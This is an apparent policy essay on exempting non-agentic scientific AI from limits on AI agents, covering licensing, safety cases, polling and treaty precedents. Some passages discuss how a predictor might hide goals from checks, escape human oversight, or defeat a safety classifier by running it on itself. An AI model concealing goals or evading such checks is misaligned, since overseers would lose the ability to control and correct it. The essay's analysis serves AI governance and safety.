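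The Montreal procedure would be harder to apply to AI in one respect. Replacements for CFC inhalers were on the way, so members could expect exemption requests to fall and ask questions if they didn't. If non-agentic AI is as useful to science as its supporters hope, its use will grow every year, and a regulator won't be able to tell from the amount of use alone whether the exemption is working or being abused.

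## Granting, reviewing and ending an exemption

Under the Montreal Protocol, governments had to request CFCs for inhalers every year, so members could refuse them. An AI exemption could likewise require developers to apply, or it could let them decide for themselves that their systems qualify.

### Claiming an exemption or applying for one

Under a general exemption, a developer decides for itself that its system meets the definition of non-agentic and starts work. It has to defend that decision only if someone finds out about the system and challenges it. Under a licence, the developer has to convince the regulator before it starts, and any doubt counts against the developer. The general exemption suits a university group that can't spend months on paperwork, but it is also the easiest kind for developers to apply to systems it wasn't meant to cover.

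Aguirre combines the two in his rules on liability. A developer of a small system only has to supply credible estimates showing that the system's compute is no more than a tenth of his caps. A developer that relies on its system being passive or narrow needs a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A government agency or an auditor it has credentialed must approve the safety case. A similar division would work for an exemption. Small, narrow systems could qualify by filing a short notice, while large general predictors and anything that covers virology would need a licence.

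An automatic test would be cheaper, but *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no program can classify every agent correctly. Given any such program, someone can build an agent that runs the program on itself, then does something harmful if the result is "safe" and something harmless if the result is "unsafe". A test that calls every doubtful system unsafe is also wrong about this agent, but the error is only that a harmless system is refused. This is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the applicant.

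The United States already has something like a licensing system, though no statute establishes it. In mid-2026 OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. Under an informal arrangement like this, a developer has no published test to meet and no formal decision to appeal. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would write a blocking power into law.

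### What a safety case has to show

A safety case for a non-agentic system must show that training gave it no goals, and that the installed system can't act or choose its next step without a person. It must also address the risks that someone will turn the system into an agent or misuse it, and that the system will make errors. Lu and Bengio accept that Scientist AI would need independent verification and operational controls, so evidence about the model alone isn't enough.

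LawZero's formal safety case of July 2026, the paper by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, addresses only the claim about goals. It starts with a harm that the designers specify, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail raises the odds of that harm by more than a chosen amount, compared with a system that never answers. The main theorem is

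$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Bengio and colleagues group randomly initialised predictors by similar training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the correct probabilities. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most by which training can multiply that share. If at most one in a billion predictors in any group were dangerous and training multiplied that share by 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

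Bengio and colleagues expect $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, Scientist AI screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and harming 100 users would take 100 wrong safety judgements per user, or 10,000 in all. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 is 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. They call this an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. The number depends heavily on that assumption, though, because a single flaw, such as underrating the danger of any politely worded reply, could cause all 10,000 errors, and far more than one predictor in 10<sup>20,000</sup> might have that flaw.

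They expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small because training never rewards a predictor for what its answers cause. *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues against this that the best predictor is likely to pursue goals, because doing so is a more general way of solving problems than using a collection of rules of thumb. If so, training for accuracy alone would favour dangerous predictors. One reader objected that developers fit predictors to past observations rather than starting with an agent trapped in a box. In response to a similar worry, Bengio and colleagues argue that a hidden planner would either reveal its goals in its written explanations or have to give answers that increase its loss. They concede that beliefs the planner can't put into words might escape this check.

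The argument has other assumptions that a regulator would need to examine:

- **Neutral data.** Nobody has chosen the data or the starting weights of the theories to steer the answers. The data must also contain enough information to recognise the relevant dangers, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.
- **A fresh start.** The developer doesn't begin with an existing language model. A company that did so to save money would need a different argument.
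- **An adequate guardrail.** Answers that are acceptable one by one must also be acceptable together. If each answer may raise the odds of a harm by 0.1 per cent, 5,000 answers could raise them almost 150-fold.

Nobody can calculate $R_{\text{shell}}$ or $C_{\text{bad}}$ in practice. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but finding none would not prove it. They also say it is hard to certify from a system's behaviour that its training ignored consequences, so a regulator would need the training records. The guarantee covers only a single predictor, not several interacting ones.

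LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, says that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This overstates the paper's accuracy results, which hold only in the limit of unlimited computing power. The paper is best read as a template for one part of a safety case, since no finished system exists to license yet. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

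### One laboratory's application

Suppose a developer gets a licence for a general predictor trained on 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The pharmacologist's laboratory wants to use it to find drugs that damage the liver less. The laboratory needs its own licence, because the developer's licence can't cover whatever each customer connects to the model.

The application describes the whole installation, including the model, the software that passes questions to it, the database it can read, the robot in the next room and the four scientists who may approve experiments. The laboratory also plans to train the model further on its own test results, using 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Aguirre would count this together with the original training, so the laboratory declares a total of 8.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Under MIRI's draft agreement, that total would be above the monitoring threshold but below the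 upper limit of 10<sup>24</sup>.

To get the exemption, the laboratory runs the model without internet access, code execution, automatic ordering of chemicals or a direct link to the robot. The model keeps no memory between questions, although a scientist may attach earlier results by hand. It can still use the read-only database and one named program that calculates the properties of molecules. These restrictions slow the laboratory only slightly, because its cell experiments take far longer than the approvals.

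The developer supplies the evidence about training, and the laboratory supplies the evidence about its own installation. After inspecting the site, the regulator grants a one-year licence and publishes its reasons, leaving out trade secrets. The regulator should have a deadline for deciding, perhaps 60 days, but a missed deadline shouldn't count as approval, because an understaffed regulator would then grant exemptions it hadn't reviewed.

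The licence also says what happens when the installation changes:

| Change | What the laboratory has to do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Updated database with the same permissions | Record it | The system can't do anything new |
| More training | Declare the new total, and reapply if it crosses a threshold | The model may be more capable |
| Memory between questions | Reapply | The system could keep a plan from one question to the next |
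| Network access | Reapply | The system could reach computers that nobody has listed |
| Automatic execution of its recommendations | Reapply under the rules for agents | Nobody would be making each choice |

A regulator might accept memory if a scientist runs every test, or automatic execution of a fixed list of tests, but a system with both can pursue a project by itself. Because small changes can add up in this way, the regulator should compare each modified system with the installation it first approved, as well as with the latest version.

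At renewal, the laboratory reports what it found, how many recommendations its scientists rejected and anything that went wrong. It also asks to use another 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for training. That would bring the total to 1.03 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which under MIRI's draft would require the executive council to approve an exception by a two-thirds vote. The laboratory cuts the new training to 1.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> to stay under the limit. If it hadn't applied for renewal, the licence would have expired.

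If a country has 1,000 exempt sites and each annual renewal review takes ten working days, the regulator needs about 45 full-time reviewers. Longer licences for narrow systems would free some of them to review the general predictors.

In the second year, the pharmacologist's assistant connects the model to the robot with a script, and the system chooses 60 tests over a weekend. The pharmacologist finds out on Monday, disconnects the robot and tells the regulator. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act would give frontier developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, down from 15 days in the June draft. A similar deadline would be reasonable here. The regulator bans the robot from the project during its investigation but lets the scientists keep asking the model questions. A laboratory that hid the script should lose its licence altogether, since otherwise it would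 have little reason to report.

A partial suspension like this isn't always possible. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone, as the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* recounts. Before licensing a predictor, the regulator should require the developer to show that it can cut off one customer without affecting the rest. Otherwise a breach in one laboratory could interrupt research in hundreds of others, and the regulator might be reluctant to act.

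### Duties that travel with the model

If the laboratory then sells its improved model to a company that makes hospital software, the model's conditions should still apply. The buyer should need a licence before it receives any files, and the seller should hand over the compute record and tell the regulator where each copy is. The same duties should apply to anything the buyer makes from the model, including a smaller model trained on the original's answers.

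Liability can give sellers a reason to check their buyers. For systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable, Aguirre proposes joint and several liability, which lets an injured person recover the full amount from any of the responsible parties. If the hospital-software company had only £500,000 and turned the predictor into an agent that caused £2 million of harm, the laboratory and the developer might have to pay the remaining £1.5 million. That would be harsh on a laboratory that had followed the rules, so a fair law would protect a seller that had confirmed the buyer's licence and had no reason to expect the conversion.

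These duties can't be enforced once anyone can download the model. Aguirre would not exempt open-weight models from safety criteria, and would have regulators assume that users will remove any guardrail they can. Most of the conditions on an exempt predictor concern the software and people around it, so publishing the weights removes nearly all of them. The exemption should therefore allow publication only if the model would be safe enough as part of an agent, which is plausible for a protein-structure predictor but not for a highly capable general one.

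### When the regulator depends on those it licenses

Licensing carries the risk that the regulator will come to rely on the companies it is supposed to check. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, congressional investigators blamed Boeing's influence over its regulator, among other causes.

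An AI regulator could depend even more on the companies it regulates. Few people understand how to build something like Scientist AI, and many of them work with Bengio. If only one developer has a licensed general predictor, refusing to renew its licence would stop work at every laboratory that uses the predictor. The regulator might even rely on the predictor to judge other AI systems, since LawZero presents monitoring frontier AI as an ideal use for it.

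Some safeguards are fairly simple. The FRONTIER Act would create a public register of large frontier developers and have the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, report every year on whether AI auditors remain independent of the companies they audit. An exemption law could go further and have the regulator assign auditors, paid from a levy on the whole industry, so that applicants couldn't choose lenient ones. The law could also fund outside researchers to look for flaws in each safety case. These measures wouldn't solve the shortage of experts, which is another reason not to require a licence for every small system.

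### How the limit might end

An exemption matters only while there is a limit, so its drafter needs to know how the limit could end. Governments and companies often leave this vague. Anthropic acknowledged that a credible pause must specify what lifts it and who decides, but specified neither, according to a critical article from the National University of Singapore. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence sets two conditions for lifting it, broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, as You On AI Field Guide's *Statement on Superintelligence* reports. But it would be hard to tell when either had been met.

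*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys treaties on weapons, climate and the ozone layer and finds none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. The treaties mostly cover withdrawal by a single country. Finke also grades seven ways to relax or end a compute limit. In the table, accuracy means how well each one tracks whether AI has become safe enough, and the last column adds the likely effect on exempt systems.

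| Exit condition | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Effect on exempt systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Laboratories have to keep renewing their licences |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Developers can build predictors and wait to convert them |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | One country's predictors can suddenly become agents |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | One careless laboratory can prolong the limit for everyone |
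| A global AI project | Medium | High | Exempt systems may be the main general AI outside the project |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | A good record in exempt laboratories can count as evidence |
| Conditions that a new body sets later | Not graded | Not graded | Depends on the body |

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the limit. If governments couldn't agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. But a government that wants the limit to end only has to reject every proposal and wait. Keeping the limit in place until everyone agrees would avoid this, but Finke warns that governments with no acceptable way out are more likely to break the rules.

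Countries could also withdraw at four months' notice. Finke bases this period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up. But a country that already has a very capable exempt predictor wouldn't need to build anything, and could turn the predictor into an agent on the day its notice expires. Governments should account for this when they set the notice period.

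The exempt class could also help to end the limit safely. One of Finke's possible conditions for ending the limit is that developers have built a class of AI that has provable safety guarantees and delivers a significant share of the economic benefits of unrestricted AI. Scientist AI might one day meet this condition, but LawZero's theorem doesn't yet satisfy it, because nobody can measure the quantities in the theorem's bound. Several years of licensed use would show how often laboratories break the rules and how much useful science they do, but a clean record wouldn't prove that a more capable predictor has no hidden goals.

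If governments raise the limit in steps, they could raise it for exempt systems first. If the limit lapses, the exemption has no purpose, and its conditions on memory, network access and copying would normally lapse too. That would be dangerous with the most capable predictors, because anyone who had one could then legally convert it into an autonomous agent. The duties to secure the weights and record copies should therefore be in a separate law with its own expiry date.

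## Whether the exemption makes limits easier to pass

An exemption matters only if a legislature passes a limit. Bengio and colleagues hope that an exemption will make this easier, but so far there is little evidence that it will. Voters like medical AI, but most already support limits, and the most powerful opponents of limits object for reasons that have little to do with medicine.

### Whose objections the exemption answers

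The exemption addresses the objection of a patient who fears that a pause would delay her treatment. It addresses similar concerns among biologists and health ministries, because medicine and much of biology would slow down only a little if a person made each choice instead of an AI agent. Mathematicians and AI researchers would lose much more.

The exemption does little for companies that sell agents or for militaries that want faster cyber operations, since a predictor wouldn't meet the needs of either. A government that thinks it is in a race wants to know that its rival has stopped building agents, and an exemption at home doesn't help it find out. An exemption in the rival's country might worry it more, since inspectors can't easily distinguish exempt training from restricted training.

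The exemption could still divide the industry. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that bans on Sunday alcohol sales were supported both by Baptists, who disapproved of drinking, and by bootleggers, who sold more when the shops were shut. A company that sells only protein models might likewise support a limit that keeps larger rivals from selling agents to the same laboratories. But some of the largest developers make both protein models and agents. Google DeepMind would keep AlphaFold but lose its proof-writing agents, so the exemption would only reduce its losses.

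| Group | Main objection to a limit | Does the exemption answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and voters who want cures | Treatments will arrive later | Largely, if exempt systems deliver the treatments |
| Biologists and health ministries | They will lose useful tools | Largely |
| Mathematicians and AI researchers | Their work will slow down | Only partly |
| Companies selling narrow scientific tools | The limit might cover their products | Yes, if the definition is clear |
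| Companies selling agents | They will lose their main product | No |
| Militaries | They will lose speed and cyber capability | No |
| Governments that see a race | A rival will overtake them | No |
| Countries far behind the leaders | Others will keep the benefits | Only with guaranteed access |

### What polls have found

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Americans what impact they expected AI to have over ten years in 13 areas. For medical research, 57 per cent expected a positive impact and 16 per cent a negative one, and the positive share was the same among Democrats and Republicans. In the other 12 areas, more people expected harm than benefit.

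People are less keen on AI in the clinic. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 43 per cent thought AI would do more good than harm in health care and 45 per cent thought the opposite. When asked to imagine that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 81 per cent still wanted to rely on both together, and 3 per cent on the AI alone. An exemption that requires a person to make each choice fits this preference.

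An exemption might be less popular if AI companies asked for it. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 71 per cent thought the companies were trying to encourage AI's use for scientific and medical advances, but 78 per cent thought they were trying to give themselves more power.

Most Americans also support limits without hearing about any exemption. According to Common Dreams, a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive pollster, found that 68 per cent of respondents, including 63 per cent of Republicans, supported the Sanders and Casar proposal to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent held that view in a poll by AP-NORC, which has no campaign to promote. About eight in ten wanted the government to give priority to keeping AI under human control. In a survey described in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact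 How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026), 58 per cent opposed companies building superintelligent AI, although the survey defined it as smarter than humans at nearly everything, "including scientific research".

The most relevant survey for an exemption is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which the Future of Life Institute published. It asked about "expert-level AI", which it defined as autonomous systems that pursue complex goals and can carry out research "from start to finish without human guidance". Curing diseases was a good reason to develop such systems for 83 per cent of respondents. Yet 64 per cent supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, according to Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). At least 47 per cent must have given both answers,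 because

$$83+64-100=47$$

For these people, the hope of cures wasn't a reason to reject a pause. An exemption would give them more of what they want, but they already support the pause. The exemption could win over only people among the other 36 per cent, and the survey doesn't show how many of them had medicine in mind.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) tested how firm support for a ban is by making people choose between two policies. A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's beat no regulation by 63 to 17 per cent, but lost to mandatory safety standards by 66 to 21.

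| Source | Sample and date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 adults, 29 September to 5 October 2025 | Is curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI? | 83% good, 8% bad |
| Future of Life Institute | Same survey | Immediate pause on advanced AI until proven safe | 64% support |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,330 adults, 17 February to 20 March 2026 | AI's impact on medical research over ten years | 57% positive, 16% negative |
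| Quinnipiac University | 1,397 adults, 19 to 23 March 2026 | Will AI do more good or harm in health care? | 43% good, 45% harm |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, 10 to 11 June 2026 | Mandatory standards or a temporary ban? | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| Common Dreams, on Data for Progress | Over 1,300 likely voters, published 9 September 2026 | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
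| Labow, on AP-NORC | 2,140 adults, 24 to 28 September 2026 | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
| Mousicos, on Bryson Gillette | 1,000 registered voters, end of September 2026 | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose |

### The missing experiment

No published poll or academic survey appears to have asked people about the same limit with and without an exemption for science. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asked people how much they agreed with banning AI that is smarter than humans, and with a global ban on data centres large enough to train it. Neither proposed ban included any exemptions.

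The AI Policy Institute's forced-choice poll questions come closest to testing whether an exemption would help, and the results are discouraging for supporters of a ban. When asked to choose, 66 per cent preferred mandatory standards to a ban, and a ban with an exemption would have to win over at least 23 of those 66 percentage points to beat standards. The institute also found that support for banning local data centres was 57 per cent when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, but 38 per cent when the alternative included safety rules and other protections. An exemption would soften the ban rather than the alternative, so it might win back some voters who prefer a middle course. But opponents could also appeal to those voters by promising to keep medical AI under ordinary safety rules without a ban.

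A pollster could test fairly cheaply whether the exemption raises public support for limits. People would be randomly assigned to read about a limit on autonomous agents, either with or without a sentence exempting AI that only answers questions. If support were 60 per cent without the exemption and 65 per cent with it, the poll would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A third group could read both the exemption and the main objection to it, that companies might disguise agents as exempt systems.

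Even a large effect might not matter much in Congress. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues. Legislators who vote against a popular limit may therefore lose few votes.

### The debate of September 2026

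Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence when he announced his bill on 3 September, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Casar later told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and spoke of "medical breakthroughs", evidently to reassure people who want cures. Some employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill. But Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass, because Republicans controlled Congress and members had struggled to agree on even milder rules.

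The objections reported in the press were not about scientific AI. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for AI safety, praised the sponsors but withheld its endorsement. Roll Call reports that its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said "a more measured approach is necessary". At the United Nations that week, President Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Casar said that some people, including in the tech industry, opposed a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement.

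The heads of two leading developers had taken a similar position. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if other countries and companies paused too, and that Dario Amodei favoured trying to slow down if other countries did. An exemption for science would not meet either condition, since both depend on other countries acting too.

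The published accounts of the bill describe no exemption for science, so Congress was never offered one, and the bill's failure is not evidence that exemptions don't work. Party control alone could also have been enough to stop the bill, and opponents who expect a bill to fail have little reason to list every objection. The medical argument might become much more prominent if a ban came close to passing. Still, the opponents mostly talked about China and how drastic the bill was, so it is doubtful that a medical clause would have changed the outcome.

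Making a limit milder may attract more legislators than adding an exemption would. The FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, which rely on testing rather than a ban, both have Republicans among their authors, although neither had become law by early December.

The race argument is also less persuasive to voters than to the president. In March, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters which was riskier, letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict rules that might let a country like China take the lead. Limited regulation was the greater risk for 43 per cent of voters, and strict rules were for 33 per cent. Among Republicans, 48 per cent said limited regulation was riskier.

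### How an exemption could weaken a limit

Once a limit is in force, companies with exempt products will have a strong interest in widening the exemption. A developer might ask to let its predictor remember earlier questions, then run code, then order supplies. Each request could sound reasonable, and a patients' group might support it. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that a small group with a lot to gain organises more easily than a large public in which each person has little at stake. Low public interest in AI would make the public even less likely to organise against these requests. But some exempt companies would also defend the limit, as Yandle's bootleggers did, because it protects them from competition by agents.

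Other industries would ask for exemptions too. If hospitals can have one, banks could ask for one to detect fraud, and power companies to prevent blackouts. Something similar happened in the EU's carbon market. From 2013, industry was meant to buy more of its pollution permits, but industries that might otherwise move abroad continued to get many for free, and the first list of these industries had more than 150 entries. Still, the free permits didn't raise the total cap on emissions. A compute limit could work the same way, with a share of a fixed national allowance set aside for science, so each new exemption would take computing power from existing ones. A ban on agents has no total to divide, so it would need a clear principle for deciding what to exempt. An exemption based on a system's design has one, because it depends on what the system does rather than which industry is asking.

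A partial limit also lets leaders claim success while the dangerous activity continues. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. They had tried to agree on a complete ban and failed, largely over inspections. To win the support of American military chiefs, President Kennedy promised to continue a vigorous programme of underground tests, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. A complete ban didn't open for signature until 1996, and it still isn't in force.

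The same could happen to an AI limit if the exemption let companies keep developing agents as "research tools". Voters who heard that Congress had dealt with dangerous AI would have less reason to ask what the companies were still building.

### Why a limit without an exemption might fail

The test-ban treaty also supports the other side of the argument. It ended most of the radioactive fallout from testing, which had alarmed the public, and a complete ban wasn't achievable in 1963. Rejecting the treaty because it allowed underground tests would probably have led to more fallout and no fewer underground tests. Whether the comparison favours an AI exemption depends on what the exemption allows. Underground tests still helped governments develop weapons, whereas a well-written exemption for non-agentic AI would leave the most dangerous systems banned.

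Lawmakers can also set aside a strict limit the first time it hurts a sympathetic group. Since 1958, American law had banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, whatever its benefits. In March 1977, the Food and Drug Administration proposed banning the sweetener saccharin after studies linked it to tumours in rats. Saccharin was then the only calorie-free sweetener on the American market, and people with diabetes were among those who protested. Congress blocked the ban that November and repeatedly extended the block. Scientists later concluded that the rat tumours didn't indicate a danger to people.

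Without an exemption, a ban on AI agents would be vulnerable to the same kind of protest. If the ban stopped a promising cancer project, Congress might hurriedly pass an exemption drafted by the project's developer. Writing a narrow exemption beforehand would be safer, because nobody would be under pressure to save a particular project.

Campaigners can attract broad support without specifying any exemption. The conservative commentator Steve Bannon, the former national security adviser Susan Rice and five Nobel laureates all signed the Future of Life Institute's statement against superintelligence (Transformer, *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*). But signing a statement is easier than voting for a law. A legislator has to respond when a hospital in her district asks whether it can keep its software, and an exemption gives her an answer.

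### Offering other countries access

A country far behind in AI gains some safety from a limit on agents whether or not it joins, since preventing a catastrophe in California also protects people elsewhere. It therefore needs another reason to accept inspections or turn away developers looking for somewhere to build agents. Countries with the best scientific AI could offer access to it in return, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered help with civilian reactors.

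The Montreal Protocol gives some grounds for optimism. China and India stayed out at first, partly because replacing CFCs would be expensive. In 1990 the members created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. It started at $160 million over three years, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The members had also agreed to restrict trade with non-members, so the money wasn't the only incentive.

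Scientific AI can work as an incentive to join only if members can withhold it from countries that refuse. AlphaFold's published structures can't serve this purpose, because anyone can already download them. A powerful predictor whose weights stay at a guarded site would be more useful, since members could let foreign scientists send it questions and cut off a country that broke the rules.

The same arrangement would make the recipients dependent on the owners. Suppose access is worth $2 billion a year to a country, and hosting unrestricted data centres instead would earn it $1.5 billion. It should join only if it is more than 75 per cent confident that the access will continue, and it would have reasons to doubt that. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing Covid vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but reached its first billion only in January 2022, after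 rich countries had bought much of the early supply. In June 2026 the US government forced the suspension of Anthropic's most capable models, which would also worry any country whose hospitals relied on an American predictor.

Keeping copies of the predictor in several member countries would make access more reliable, but each host could then turn its copy into an agent. As a compromise, an international body could control the copies and let each host use them but not remove the weights. The members would also have to pay for laboratories and clinical trials, because a country that can't test or manufacture a drug gains little from a model that can suggest one.

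Shared access would probably appeal most to poorer countries with pressing health needs and no leading AI companies. At first, though, other countries' cooperation matters more. The Netherlands and Taiwan, which supply essential chipmaking equipment and chips, can afford to buy scientific AI, and China can build its own. Poorer countries' cooperation will matter more later, as developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, and so in more places.

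The proposal that Sanders and Casar summarise would commit the United States to seeking international agreements, and their summary mentions export controls as a way to stop other countries from building superintelligence. The summary doesn't mention any offer to share scientific AI. Adding one would require relatively little of the United States and might win over countries that would resent export controls alone. China would still need a different bargain, based on evidence that the United States had stopped building the agents it was asking China not to build.
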